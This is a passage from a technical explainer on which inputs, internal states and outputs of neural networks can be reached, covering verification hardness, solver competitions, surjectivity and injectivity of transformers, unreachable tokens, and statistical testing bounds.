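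Fewer combinations are unreachable when a criterion combines only a few neurons at a time. With n inputs, a group of up to n first-layer neurons in general position can produce every combination of on and off. With two inputs, two neurons can therefore produce all four combinations, but three neurons can produce only seven of their eight. For groups of three, DeepCT's dense coverage, which counts combinations separately, then cannot exceed 87.5%, and its sparse coverage, which counts only groups with every combination covered, is always 0%. For groups of four, dense coverage cannot exceed 68.75%.

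For digit images with 784 pixels, this argument does not exclude any combination of states of a few first-layer neurons. Limits on the pixel values, or the requirement that the image show a digit, may still exclude some combinations. Neurons in deeper layers can also depend on one another, as g depends on h1 and h2.

Counting only reachable combinations would correct the score, but the tester would first need to know which of DeepCT's millions of combinations are reachable.

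### Why the problem becomes hard at the second layer

Interval bounds can determine almost instantly whether a first-layer neuron can turn on, but determining this for a second-layer neuron may require an enormous search. *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* (Froese, Grillo and Skutella, 2024) proves that, for networks with one layer of ReLU neurons followed by a weighted sum, deciding whether the sum can ever be positive is *NP-complete*. Deciding whether a second-layer neuron can turn on is the same problem.

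A tester can quickly check a proposed solution to an NP-complete problem, in this case by running the proposed input and seeing whether the neuron turns on. No known algorithm can always find a solution, or rule one out, in time bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size, and most researchers believe none exists. It is also not known whether every unreachable neuron has a short proof of unreachability that a tester could check as quickly as an input.

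The proof turns a known hard problem into a network. The problem starts with a set of points joined by weighted connections, where the weights can be negative. The goal is to divide the points into two groups so that the connections between the groups have a positive total weight. The network has one input for each point and two neurons for each connection. For points i and j, the neurons compute relu(xᵢ − xⱼ) and relu(xⱼ − xᵢ), which add up to |xᵢ − xⱼ|. The network multiplies this sum by the connection's weight and adds the results for all connections.

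Suppose points A and B are connected with weight 1, B and C with weight 1, and A and C with weight −3. Setting B to 1 and the other two to 0 gives 1 + 1 − 0 = 2, so separating B from A and C is a solution. The number of possible divisions grows from three for three points to more than 500 trillion for 50. Froese and colleagues show that the sum can be positive only if one of these divisions has a positive total, so deciding whether the neuron can turn on solves the original problem.

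Guy Katz and colleagues, who developed the SMT solver Reluplex, had already proved a hardness result for networks with one hidden layer and several outputs. Froese and colleagues show that the problem is still hard with a single output. Their result also holds for any set of inputs that contains a small ball around some point, so restricting the domain to a tiny box does not make the worst cases easy.

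They also study whether a network is *surjective*, meaning that every possible output value has an input that produces it. For these two-layer networks with one output, this too is NP-complete. (Researchers have since studied surjectivity in transformers as well.)

Proving that a neuron state cannot occur can be easier when the network has few inputs. The simplest exact methods check the activation regions one by one. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) reports that their running time grows roughly as n^((ℓ−1)d) for a network with ℓ layers and d inputs, where n reflects the number of neurons. With two layers and n = 100, this is 10⁴ for two inputs, 10¹⁰ for five and 10¹⁵⁶⁸ for 784. The paper also shows that no method can be essentially faster in the worst case if a widely believed assumption about the difficulty of logic problems is true.

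### What solvers can handle in practice

Trained networks are rarely the worst cases, so solvers often do much better than the theory suggests. The annual verification competition measures their performance. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams competed on 25 sets of problems that year. In July 2026, eleven teams competed on 30 sets. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, which combines optimized linear bounds with branch and bound, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main part of the competition.

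The best results on four sets show how performance varies with size:

| Task | Network size | Inputs | Problems solved by the best tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 300 neurons | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Safety of control systems | 1,000–4,000 parameters | 2–6 | 12 of 12 |
| Predicting the remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 parameters | 400–800 | 62 of 62 |
| Classifying photographs | 2.5–3.8 million parameters | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |

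The original solver took from seconds to days to solve each problem on the collision-avoidance networks, and it never finished some problems. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 problems with a limit of 116 seconds per problem.

The competition's vision transformers had only two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters, because their designers shrank them to make verification feasible. Factors other than size also make verification hard. In another set, researchers deliberately included hard problems about image classifiers trained to resist small changes, and the best tool solved only 38 of 60. A program called Relusplitter can make a network harder to verify without changing its outputs, by rewriting it so that more neurons could be either on or off.

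These problems mostly concern a network's outputs, but a tester can adapt the method to a neuron by removing all later layers and treating the neuron's input sum as the output. Each target needs a separate check, so allowing 100 seconds for each of the 94,059 neurons in the largest network in the DeepXplore experiments would take up to 109 days on one machine.

The declared domains in the image problems are also much smaller than a tester of neuron coverage would want. Most cover only slight variations of a single photograph. For the classifiers trained to resist changes, no colour value can change by more than 8/255 of its range. A proof that a neuron stays off for these variations does not apply to other photographs. The control-system problems cover every state within fixed limits, but they have at most six inputs.

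### When a solver's proof is wrong

A proof of unreachability is only as reliable as the solver that produced it. Ladner and colleagues recorded incorrect results or missing counterexamples for eight of the 13 competing tools. Most came from one tool, Agate, whose developer blames a late bug in the code that reported counterexamples. The winner had one, and the second-place tool, Vibecheck, which its developers wrote over two months with the AI programming assistant Claude Code, had none.

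A tester can check a claim that a neuron state is reachable by running the input said to produce it. A false proof of unreachability is harder to notice, because the tester may never come across an input that disproves it. For this reason, some of the competition's problems have known answers or deliberately hidden counterexamples. The organizers hope to eventually require tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

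Rounding can also cause errors, because many solvers reason about exact real numbers while computers store numbers with limited precision. If a proof shows only that a neuron's sum never exceeds 0, a rounding error might still make the sum slightly positive. The organizers standardize the software and hardware used to check counterexamples so that borderline results are repeatable, but a different machine might still produce a different result.

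One competitor, SobolBox, sometimes reports that a violation is impossible when its search has only failed to find one. It samples inputs, searches near the best samples for the highest and lowest outputs, and treats these as the limits of the network's output. Its developer describes such results as high-confidence but unsound, meaning that they can be wrong. They are useful guesses, but a tester should still treat the targets as undecided.

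### Neurons that nobody has seen fire

In 2023, Elena Voita and colleagues reported that some language-model neurons never activated on a large collection of text. Other text might still activate them, so showing that they are unreachable would require a proof that no input can activate them.

A neuron that never fires on a large collection of text is unlikely to fire often, but it could still fire occasionally. Suppose it has a one in ten million chance of firing on each word, independently of the others. The chance that it stays silent over ten million words is about 0.37, the same as the chance that 1,000 random tests miss h3. In practice, words are not independent, and a neuron might respond only to a programming language or a kind of document that the collection lacks.

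Trying every possible text is infeasible, because a vocabulary of 50,000 words or word fragments allows about 10⁴⁷ sequences that are only ten items long.

For some neurons, a short calculation could replace the search. Many language models rescale the list of numbers entering a layer so that its geometric length never exceeds a fixed limit R. If a neuron's weights have length W and its added constant is b, the sum it receives is at most W × R + b. With W = 2, R = 10 and b = −25, the sum is never above −5, so no text can turn the neuron on. With b = −15, the upper bound is 5, so the calculation doesn't settle whether any text can turn the neuron on, even if none has in a billion words.

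## Whether a continuous input space has unreachable inputs or outputs

The word "unreachable" can describe an input, an internal state or an output, and each raises a different question. With inputs from 0 to 1, the five-neuron network gives these answers:

| Question | Example | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Can anyone supply this input? | x = 0.7 | Yes, by running the program on 0.7 |
| Can this internal state arise? | h4 on | No, because h4 needs an input above 2 |
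| Can the network produce this output? | y = 2 | No, because y is at most 1.1 |

If the domain includes every real number, h4 can turn on and y reaches 2 at about x = 1.009. But y is not negative for any x, so an output of −1 is unreachable on every domain.

### The argument over unreachable inputs

One view is that every input in the accepted range is reachable. A network that accepts numbers from 0 to 1 will process any of them, so on this view an input that nobody has run is merely untested. This is true even of inputs that are unlikely to come up at random. The chance that a random real number between 0 and 1 is exactly 0.7 is zero, but a tester can still enter 0.7.

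The opposing view is that some inputs may be unreachable when the network is part of a product, because the sensors and other software that supply its inputs may never send certain values.

Preprocessing code gives the strongest evidence that an input is unreachable. Suppose a program converts each photograph to greyscale and copies the result into the red, green and blue channels that the network expects. No image with unequal channels can then reach the network, and anyone can confirm this by reading the code. Such images become reachable if an engineer later connects a second program that sends colour images directly.

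Exclusions based on sensors are more fragile. Suppose an 8-bit sensor supplies x to the five-neuron network. It reports a whole number from 0 to 255, which the software divides by 255 to get x. The sensor uses 255 as an error code, which the software discards, so the largest possible x is 254/255, or about 0.996. Since h3 turns on only when x is above 0.999, the fault cannot occur. Now suppose the manufacturer switches to a 10-bit sensor, which reports numbers up to 1,023 and again uses the top value as an error code. The largest x is now 1,022/1,023, or about 0.99902, which turns h3 on and makes y 1.0013. The fault has become reachable although the network is the same.

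A physical limit may not hold for measurements of the thing it limits, so a network can receive inputs that exceed it. A car that cannot exceed 70 metres per second cannot move more than 7 metres in a tenth of a second, but two satellite readings of its position taken a tenth of a second apart may differ by 50 metres if the receiver briefly loses the signal.

Each view is correct for a different declared domain. Every input in the domain is reachable by definition if the domain is everything the network accepts, but some accepted inputs fall outside the domain if it includes only what the product can send. The narrower domain saves testers from working on inputs that will never occur. However, it depends on assumptions that testers can't check by analyzing the network, and a wrong assumption carries the same risk as an overly tight constraint in chip verification.

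Engineers can reduce this risk by enforcing the exclusion in code. If the software had rejected every x above 254/255, the fault would have stayed unreachable after the sensor changed, and the rejected readings would have alerted the engineers. The check works only if every input passes through it, and an attacker with direct access to the network could bypass it.

### Finite precision

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so a real network's input space is finite. A digit image of 28 by 28 pixels with 8 bits per pixel has 256⁷⁸⁴ possible values, or about 10¹⁸⁸⁸. In principle, a tester could settle every question about reachability by running them all:

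| Input | Possible values | Time at a million tests per second |
|---|---|---|
| One 8-bit number | 256 | Less than a millisecond |
| One 32-bit floating-point number from 0 to 1 | About 1.07 billion | 18 minutes |
| Two such floating-point numbers | About 1.1 × 10¹⁸ | 36,000 years |
| One 28 by 28 image | About 10¹⁸⁸⁸ | About 10¹⁸⁷⁵ years |

Exhaustive testing would therefore be easy for the five-neuron network but is impossible for a digit classifier. Even a computer a trillion times as fast would still need 10¹⁸⁶³ years to test the classifier.

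Treating the inputs as continuous lets a tool analyse whole ranges at once. A proof that h4 stays off for every real number from 0 to 1 also covers every stored number in that range, apart from possible rounding errors. However, a target can be reachable in the continuous model and unreachable on the device. Some real numbers between 0.999 and 0.9995 turn h3 on, but an 8-bit sensor cannot produce any of them, because its two highest readings are 0.996 and 1.

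### When every output has an input

A *surjective* network has an input for every possible output, so no output is unreachable. Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, study which common network designs have this property. They treat it as a safety concern because a surjective network can produce any harmful output if someone supplies the right input.

Many designs are not surjective for every choice of weights. For example, a plain ReLU network whose weights are all zero gives the same output for every input. Jiang and Haghtalab therefore ask whether a design is *almost always* surjective, meaning that for all weights outside a set of *measure zero*, the network can produce all outputs outside another set of measure zero. A set has measure zero if it takes up no volume, just as a line takes up no area in a plane.

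They argue that training involves enough randomness to make the exceptional weights very unlikely. This is plausible for ordinary training, but less so when engineers have set many of a network's weights to exactly zero.

Their main positive result concerns *pre-layer normalisation*, which is standard in transformers, the design behind most language models. A transformer passes lists of numbers, called vectors, through a series of blocks. Each part of a block calculates an adjustment to a vector x and adds it to x:

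g(x) = x + f(LN(x))

LN is layer normalisation, which rescales x to a standard size, and f is the calculation that the network has learned. The proof that g is surjective has four steps:

1. However long x is, LN(x) never exceeds a fixed length.
2. Since f is continuous and receives only vectors of limited length, the adjustment also has a maximum length M.
3. To find an input that produces a chosen output y, define F(x) = y − f(LN(x)). The length of F(x) is always less than R = M + (length of y) + 1, so F sends every point of a ball with radius R to a point in the same ball.
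4. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a continuous function from a ball to itself leaves at least one point where it is. At that point x = y − f(LN(x)), which rearranges to g(x) = y.

Suppose the input is a single number x, and the output is x plus a continuous adjustment that is always between −3 and 3. If the desired output is 10, then the output is at most 10 at x = 7 and at least 10 at x = 13. Because the output is continuous, it must equal 10 for some x from 7 to 13.

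This result holds for every continuous f and every y, without the qualifier "almost". A composition of surjective functions is surjective, so the result extends to a stack of transformer blocks. Jiang and Haghtalab also apply it to image generators that turn random noise into a picture by a fixed procedure. Every picture can be produced from some noise, though random sampling might practically never draw that noise.

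The proof requires that x can be as large as necessary. In the single-number example, if x must lie between 0 and 1, the output cannot exceed 4 and the value 10 is unreachable. Jiang and Haghtalab prove that some sequence of observations can induce almost any sequence of actions in a common type of robot controller, and suggest that the observations could be a video clip played to the robot. But a camera's pixel values also have upper and lower limits, and the theorem does not guarantee that suitable observations lie within them.

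### Designs that miss some outputs

Plain ReLU networks are not almost always surjective. Jiang and Haghtalab's proof uses networks in which every weight from the ReLU layer to one of the outputs is positive. ReLU activations are never negative, so that output cannot fall below its added constant. In the five-neuron network, for example, y sums activations with weights of 1, 100, 1 and 1. Small changes to these weights leave them positive, so the weights for which the network cannot produce some outputs take up a positive volume.

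Other ReLU networks are surjective, such as relu(x) − relu(−x), which equals x and can take any value. A tester therefore has to examine the particular network. Froese and colleagues give an exact criterion for networks with one ReLU layer followed by a weighted sum with a single output. Such a network is surjective if and only if, with all its added constants set to 0, it gives a positive output for some input and a negative output for another. Without the constants, multiplying the input by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number, so one positive output is enough to reach every positive output. Deciding whether a positive output exists is NP-complete.

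Softmax attention, which transformers use to combine information from different positions in a sequence, is not almost always surjective either. Each output is a weighted average of vectors calculated from the current and earlier inputs. For some settings of the network, a large input receives almost no weight in its own average.

A case with single numbers shows the effect. Let the inputs be a₁ and a₂, and choose the settings so that the first output is b₁ = a₁ and the weights for the second output are proportional to e^(−a₁a₂) and e^(−a₂²). If b₁ is 0, a₁ must be 0, and the second output is

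b₂ = a₂ / (e^(a₂²) + 1)

This is never more than about 0.28, because the denominator soon grows much faster than a₂, so the output pair (0, 1) is unreachable. Attention becomes surjective when the network wraps it in pre-layer normalisation, because the block then adds the original input to the result.

### Continuous vectors and typed prompts

A language model's software divides the text a user types into *tokens*, such as words or fragments of words. The model looks up a fixed vector, called an *embedding*, for each token. GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, has 50,257 tokens, so a typed prompt can supply only 50,257 different vectors at each position. The surjectivity theorem, however, assumes that someone can supply any vector.

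Jiang and Haghtalab acknowledge this and say that their theorems do not directly apply to attacks through prompts. They also prove that some pairs of consecutive outputs are unreachable for models that feed their output back in as the next input, as language models do when writing text. Each transformer block can change the vector at a position by only a limited amount, so the whole stack can change it by at most some constant C. If the model's first output vector becomes its next input, the second output vector must lie within C of the first, so any pair further apart is unreachable.

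That result does not show what a prompt can do either, because it assumes the output vector is fed back directly. A real language model chooses a token and feeds in that token's embedding. As Jiang and Haghtalab point out, a model that cannot produce some outputs may still be able to produce every harmful one.

Their experiment with GPT-2 also used vectors instead of text. They chose 20 sentences from 2025 *New York Times* articles, which GPT-2 could not have seen in training, and 25 sequences of random words. For each target token, they adjusted an input vector in small steps until the model produced that token at that position. This succeeded for all 45 sequences and took about ten seconds per token. They conclude that a model's ability to produce a sentence is not always evidence that the sentence was in its training data. But they supplied an adjusted vector for every output token, whereas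 a user types a prompt and lets the model continue.

Even when a suitable input exists, finding it may take too much computation. Jiang and Haghtalab doubt that this offers much protection, since attackers need to succeed only some of the time and already find many working attacks. The attacker also has to know the desired output in advance. An attacker therefore learns nothing by making a model repeat a dangerous recipe word for word, but one who knows the path a drone must take to hit a building could do real damage by finding the input that produces it.

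Whether an output is reachable also depends on how the system chooses tokens. Many systems sample at random from the model's probabilities. A softmax output layer, which turns scores into probabilities, gives every token a probability above zero, so with exact arithmetic, sampling can produce any text after any prompt. Under *greedy decoding*, the system always takes the token with the highest score, so some outputs may be impossible. Rounding can also make outputs impossible under sampling. In 32-bit arithmetic, a token whose score is about 104 or more below the highest gets a probability of exactly 0.

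### How much of the hidden space prompts can reach

A language model has a finite vocabulary and can read only a limited length of text, so it has finitely many possible prompts. Without random sampling, each prompt produces one hidden state (a vector of activations) at a given layer and position. Finitely many points take up no volume, so almost every vector in the continuous space of hidden states is unreachable from any prompt.

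A result about *injectivity* makes the contrast sharper. A function is injective if different inputs always give different outputs. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that this is almost surely true of the function from prompts to a transformer's final hidden state at the last token. The proof works as follows:

1. Take two different prompts and measure the distance between their hidden states. If the model uses smooth activation functions, the squared distance is a very smooth (*real-analytic*) function of the weights.
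2. Such a function is either 0 everywhere or 0 only on a set of measure zero.
3. For any two prompts, it is possible to construct weights that give them different hidden states, so the function is not 0 everywhere.
4. Random starting weights therefore avoid a collision with probability 1, and training by gradient descent cannot squeeze a positive volume of possible weights into the set where collisions occur.

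The result does not cover ReLU, which is not smooth at 0. The five-neuron network, for instance, outputs 0 for every negative input. An engineer can also cause collisions deliberately, for example by giving two tokens the same embedding. But Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions among 100,000 prompts in six language models, a test that required about five billion comparisons. They also found none after reducing the precision of the weights in several models to 4 or 8 bits.

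The SipIt algorithm recovers a prompt from the hidden states at all its positions in one layer. The first state depends only on the first token, so SipIt tries tokens until one produces that state, then moves to the second position, and so on. It recovered all 100 test prompts of 20 tokens from GPT-2 Small exactly, in an average of 28 seconds.

The same idea can be used to prove that no prompt produces a given list of hidden states. If none of the 50,257 tokens produces the first state, the list is unreachable. A list of 20 states takes at most about a million checks. Nikolaou and colleagues do not give an efficient method for recovering the prompt from the last state alone, which they leave to future work.

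Reachability matters when researchers change a model's activations directly, which is called *steering*. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) describes using SipIt and prompts containing many examples to search for prompts that reproduce steered activations. It reports evidence that no such prompts exist. Turning a neuron on by steering therefore doesn't show that any text can turn it on.

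Text prompts can reach only separate points in a continuous space, but this does not make nearly all coverage targets in language models unreachable. A target such as "this neuron is on" covers a whole region of hidden states, and one prompt in the region is enough to hit it. *GenCtrl* (2026), which defines the set of outputs that a user can reach from a given starting prompt, similarly uses a coarser version of reachability because text prompts reach only separate points.

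Counting can also show that some outputs are unreachable, though it doesn't identify which ones. With greedy decoding, each prompt has one continuation. If the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ prompts of ten tokens and 10⁹⁴ possible continuations of twenty tokens, so at most about one in 10⁴⁷ of those continuations can follow a ten-token prompt. *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* (2026) studies how the set of accessible outputs grows with prompt length.

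A similar argument works when the prompt consists of continuous vectors. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) limits the size of the vectors and counts only outputs that differ by at least a set amount. When the output is long enough compared with the prompt, some outputs are unreachable. A tester cannot use any of these counts to determine whether a particular harmful sentence is unreachable.

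### Classes that can never rank first

For some named outputs, a tester can prove unreachability by examining only the last layer. A classifier's last layer receives a vector of features x and gives each class c the score w_c · x + b_c, where w_c is the class's list of weights and b_c is a constant. The class with the highest score wins. Suppose there are two features, four classes and no constants:

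| Class | Weights | Score at x = (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 0) | 4 |
| B | (0, 4) | 0 |
| C | (−4, −4) | −4 |
| D | (1, 0) | 1 |

D's weights equal half of A's plus a quarter of B's plus a quarter of C's. D's score is therefore always a weighted average of the other three scores, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. No features can make D rank first, so no input can either, whatever the earlier layers do.

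Geometrically, D lies inside the triangle with corners A, B and C. A layer with many more classes than features can have an unreachable class like this, but it doesn't have to. If the weights of a thousand classes lie at different points on a circle, each class has the highest score when x points in its direction. Adding constants can also make an unreachable class reachable. If D had a constant of 5 and the others had none, D would have the highest score at x = (0, 0).

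Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, looked for such classes in 150 published models, using a quick search followed by a slower proof:

1. The tool starts with x equal to the weights of the class it is checking.
2. If another class wins, the tool reflects x across the boundary between the two classes and tries again, up to 2,500 times. If the class ever wins, the tool has shown that some features can make it rank first.
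3. If the search fails, the class is still undecided. The tool then uses linear programming to look for an x between −100 and 100 in every feature that gives the class a higher score than all the others. If there is no solution, the class can never rank first within those limits.

None of the seven language models, which included BERT and GPT-2, had such a token. Thirteen of the 143 translation models did, all from a set of 32 published by the Helsinki language technology group. Most of the tokens were single characters or meaningless fragments, and only two were recognisable word stems. Grivas and colleagues conclude that the problem is real but unlikely to affect translation quality. They studied greedy decoding and left for future work *beam search*, which compares several partial translations and is more common in practice.

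The limit of 100 on each feature is part of the declared domain. If the layer has bias terms, a class might get the highest score only for features beyond that limit, so Grivas and colleagues checked that the features stayed within it in two of the affected models. This check supports the assumption that features stay within the limit but doesn't prove it.

A positive result from the tool shows that some vector of features would make the token rank first. It doesn't show that any text can make the earlier layers produce such a vector, so the token may still be unreachable for the whole model.

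### Tokens that no text produces

Tokens can also be unreachable as inputs. In *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024), Sander Land and Max Bartolo describe vocabulary entries that no text encodes to. They convert a token to text and back to tokens, and classify it as unreachable if the result is not the original token.

A small example shows how this can happen. Many tokenisers start with single characters and join neighbouring pieces by applying a list of rules in order:

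1. Join a and b to make ab.
2. Join b and c to make bc.
3. Join a and bc to make abc.

Given the text "abc", the first rule produces ab and c, and the other two have nothing left to join. The token abc is in the vocabulary, but no text produces it, because the third rule joins an a to a bc that follows it, and the first rule has already joined any such a to the b. Mistakes in setting up a tokeniser can create entries like this, and so can adding tokens by hand.

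The round-trip check is conclusive only if the tokeniser splits a piece of text the same way whether it stands alone or is part of a longer text. Some tokenisers add a space at the start of every text, so a word ending such as "ing" might fail the check even though it often appears within words. The tester has to allow for this before calling a token unreachable.

Even a correct proof covers only input that starts as text. A program that sends token numbers directly can supply abc without any text. The model might also generate abc, since its output layer scores every token in the vocabulary, and abc would then be part of the input for the next step. A tester who defines the domain as "all text that users can type" has to decide whether it also includes the model's earlier output.

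### What a claim of unreachability has to state

Unreachable inputs, states and outputs do exist, but only as named targets relative to a declared domain. "The model cannot produce this word" is too vague to check. A claim that someone could check would be that, with a particular set of weights and greedy decoding, no features between −100 and 100 give the word's token the highest score. In general, the claim has to specify:

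- the target, including whether it is an exact value or a region;
- the form in which inputs enter, such as pixels, typed text, token numbers or embedding vectors, and any limits on their size or length;
- the version of the system, including its weights, preprocessing and numerical precision;
- for outputs, the rule that turns scores into a result;
- the proof or exhaustive check, and every assumption it makes about sensors or other software.

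These details also show which changes require checking reachability again. Retraining changes the weights of the output layer, so a class that could never rank first before may be able to afterwards. The proof about abc still holds after retraining because it depends only on the tokeniser's rules, but a new tokeniser would invalidate it.

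## What tests can say about the inputs they did not reach

When a solver can't determine whether a target is reachable, random tests can still give an upper bound on how often inputs in use are likely to hit it. A single test's result can also apply to nearby inputs if the tester knows how quickly the network's output can change as its input changes.

### No failures in n tests

If a system fails on a fraction p of its inputs, the chance that n independent random tests all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

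upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If 1,000 randomly drawn tests all pass, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 0.3%. If the true failure rate were higher, fewer than 5% of random suites of that size would pass.

The five-neuron network's true failure rate is 0.099%. A suite of 1,000 uniformly random tests has a 37% chance of missing the fault. The tester would then report a failure rate of at most 0.3%, which is correct. The tester would need 3,025 tests to have a 95% chance of exposing the fault.

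*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses a slightly higher bound. It comes from the Clopper–Pearson interval, which divides the 5% allowance for error between a lower and an upper bound. With no failures in n tests, the upper bound is about 3.7/n, or 0.37% for 1,000 tests.

The same calculation works for coverage targets. If 1,000 random tests never turn on h3 or h4, the 95% upper bound on the share of inputs that turn on each neuron is 0.3%. The bound is the same for both, although only h3 is reachable. No finite number of random tests lowers it to 0.

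The bound applies to use only if the tests are drawn independently from the distribution of inputs the system receives in use. Suppose the tester draws numbers evenly from 0 to 1, but users only enter numbers between 0.99 and 1. The failure rate in use is then 9.9%, 33 times the bound. Tests that a tool selected to raise coverage are not a random sample of use, so 3/n does not apply to them. It does not apply to a thousand consecutive frames of one video either, because the frames are not independent. If developers keep repairing a network until it passes a fixed suite, they need new tests to calculate the bound.

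Showing that a failure rate is below one in a million takes about 3 million tests without a failure. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that even a rate of one in a million may be too high, because a language model that answers a million queries a day would produce one harmful output a day on average.

### The chance of finding something new

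Before running more tests, a tester may want to know how likely they are to find anything new. Marcel Böhme's *STADS* (2018) treats fuzzing like a biologist's survey of species, in which each test input belongs to one species. It uses the *Good–Turing estimate*, which Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed from wartime work on the Enigma codes:

chance that the next test hits a new target ≈ (targets hit exactly once) / (number of tests)

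For example, a tester divides the domain of the five-neuron network into ten equal intervals and draws ten random inputs:

| Interval | Tests |
|---|---|
| 0–0.1 | 0.02, 0.05, 0.09 |
| 0.2–0.3 | 0.21, 0.28 |
| 0.3–0.4 | 0.33 |
| 0.5–0.6 | 0.57 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 0.71, 0.76 |
| 0.8–0.9 | 0.84 |

Three intervals contain exactly one test, so the estimate is 3/10, or 30%. The true chance is 40%, because four of the ten intervals are still empty. The estimate comes from imagining each test in turn as the last one. That test would have found something new only if no other test had hit its interval, which is true of three of the ten tests.

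Unlike a coverage percentage, the estimate doesn't require the tester to know how many targets exist or which are unreachable. Tests never hit an unreachable target, so it doesn't affect the estimate.

The estimate can be 0 even when there is more to find. Suppose the targets are the on/off patterns of the first layer. In the 37% of cases where 1,000 random tests all miss h3, they hit two patterns hundreds of times each. The estimate is then 0, but the true chance of a new pattern is 0.1%. *STADS* cites a proof that the estimate's mean squared error is less than 1/n for n tests. For 1,000 tests, this guarantees only that the typical error is below about 3 percentage points.

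Böhme also uses the estimate as an upper bound on the chance that the next test exposes a first error. This makes sense if an error counts as a new species, because the chance of discovering one particular species can't exceed the chance of discovering any new species. But an input to a neural network can fail while producing an activation pattern that earlier tests already produced, so the tester has to count failures separately.

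The estimate assumes that every test comes from the same distribution, but a coverage-guided fuzzer changes its distribution whenever it covers something new. Suppose the domain has 100 intervals and a fuzzer spends 999 tests below 0.5, hitting each interval there about 20 times. The thousandth test lands just above 0.5, in a new interval, so the estimate is now 1/1,000. But the fuzzer keeps that input and alters it, so perhaps half of the next few tests will hit new intervals. The estimate is far too low because it averages over tests made before the fuzzer had an input above 0.5 to alter.

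### From one test to its neighbours

A network is *Lipschitz continuous* if some constant c limits how fast its output can change:

|f(x₁) − f(x₂)| ≤ c × |x₁ − x₂| for all inputs x₁ and x₂

Suppose the output changes by at most c per unit change in the input, and a test passes with its output a margin m below the limit. The output can't reach the limit unless the input moves by at least m/c, so every input closer than that also passes. In several dimensions, these inputs form a ball around the test input.

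In the five-neuron network, the output rises fastest above 0.999, where c is 101. A test at 0.5 gives an output of 0.5, which leaves a margin of 0.5 below the limit of 1. Dividing the margin by c gives a radius of 0.5/101, so this test guarantees correct outputs for inputs from about 0.495 to 0.505. The radius shrinks as the output approaches the limit. With well-chosen centres, 349 tests prove that every input from 0 to 0.999 satisfies the specification, which no number of random tests could prove.

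A smaller constant would greatly reduce the number of tests needed. Below 0.999 the output rises at a rate of only 1, so a tester who knew this could cover the same range with a single test at 0. But Sun and colleagues note in their work on concolic testing that finding the smallest valid constant is NP-hard. A tester can calculate a cruder one by adding up the largest possible effect of each path through the network, which gives 104 here.

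Estimating the constant from tests is dangerous. If all the tests are below 0.999, the output never changes faster than the input, and c appears to be 1. A test at 0.5 would then seem to guarantee every input strictly between 0 and 1, including the faulty ones.

The number of balls also grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Filling a ball of radius R in d dimensions takes at least (R/r)ᵈ balls of radius r, because the small balls together need at least the volume of the large one. *Generalization bounds for deep convolutional neural networks* (2019) proves that (3R/r)ᵈ are always enough when the small balls are no larger than the big one. If each small ball has a tenth of the large one's radius, the numbers are:

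| Dimensions | Balls needed, at least | Always enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 30 |
| 2 | 100 | 900 |
| 10 | 10 billion | 5.9 × 10¹⁴ |
| 784 | 10⁷⁸⁴ | about 10¹¹⁵⁸ |

The last row is the number of pixels in a small digit image. The balls can be larger if the network's slope changes gradually. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) uses balls on which a linear function approximates the network well. The approximation error then shrinks with the square of the radius, but the number of balls still grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. This version does not apply to ReLU networks because they are not smooth.

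### Estimating rare outputs of language models

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied outputs too rare for ordinary sampling to find. They used three small transformers, with one, two and four layers, and eight random sources of text, such as English words or fragments of Python code. For each combination, they chose up to 256 tokens that the model would rank first as the next token on between one in 100,000 and one in a billion random inputs. They determined the true frequencies by running about 4.3 billion random inputs. They allowed each estimation method roughly 65,536 model runs, too few to expect even one hit by ordinary sampling.

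One approach, *importance sampling*, draws tests from a distribution in which the rare event is common, then corrects for the change. In the five-neuron network, a tester could draw 1,000 inputs from 0.99 to 1 and find about 99 failures. These inputs are 100 times as common in the tests as in the full domain, so each failure counts as a hundredth of one. The estimate is 99/1,000/100, or 0.099%, which matches the true rate. But the tester has to know where failures are likely. Wu and Hilton used gradients to find tokens that raise the target's score. One version of their method treated the tokens as independent, and another changed one token at a time in a random walk.

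The other approach, *activation extrapolation*, doesn't need to find an input that produces the rare output. The better version splits each final activation vector into two parts and treats them as independent, so it can combine every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 real vectors into 4.3 billion artificial ones. A simpler version fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score.

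They measured error as p/q − ln(p/q) − 1, where p is the true probability and q the estimate. An exact estimate scores 0. The averages were:

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Bell curve | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Recombined activations | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, independent tokens | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

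A single estimate scores 1.48 if it is about 3.8 times too low or 11 times too high, so even the best method for the largest model gave rough estimates. The results also somewhat overstate how accurate the methods would be in practice, because Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates using known true probabilities, which a tester would not have. The task was also artificial, with independent input tokens and single-token outputs.

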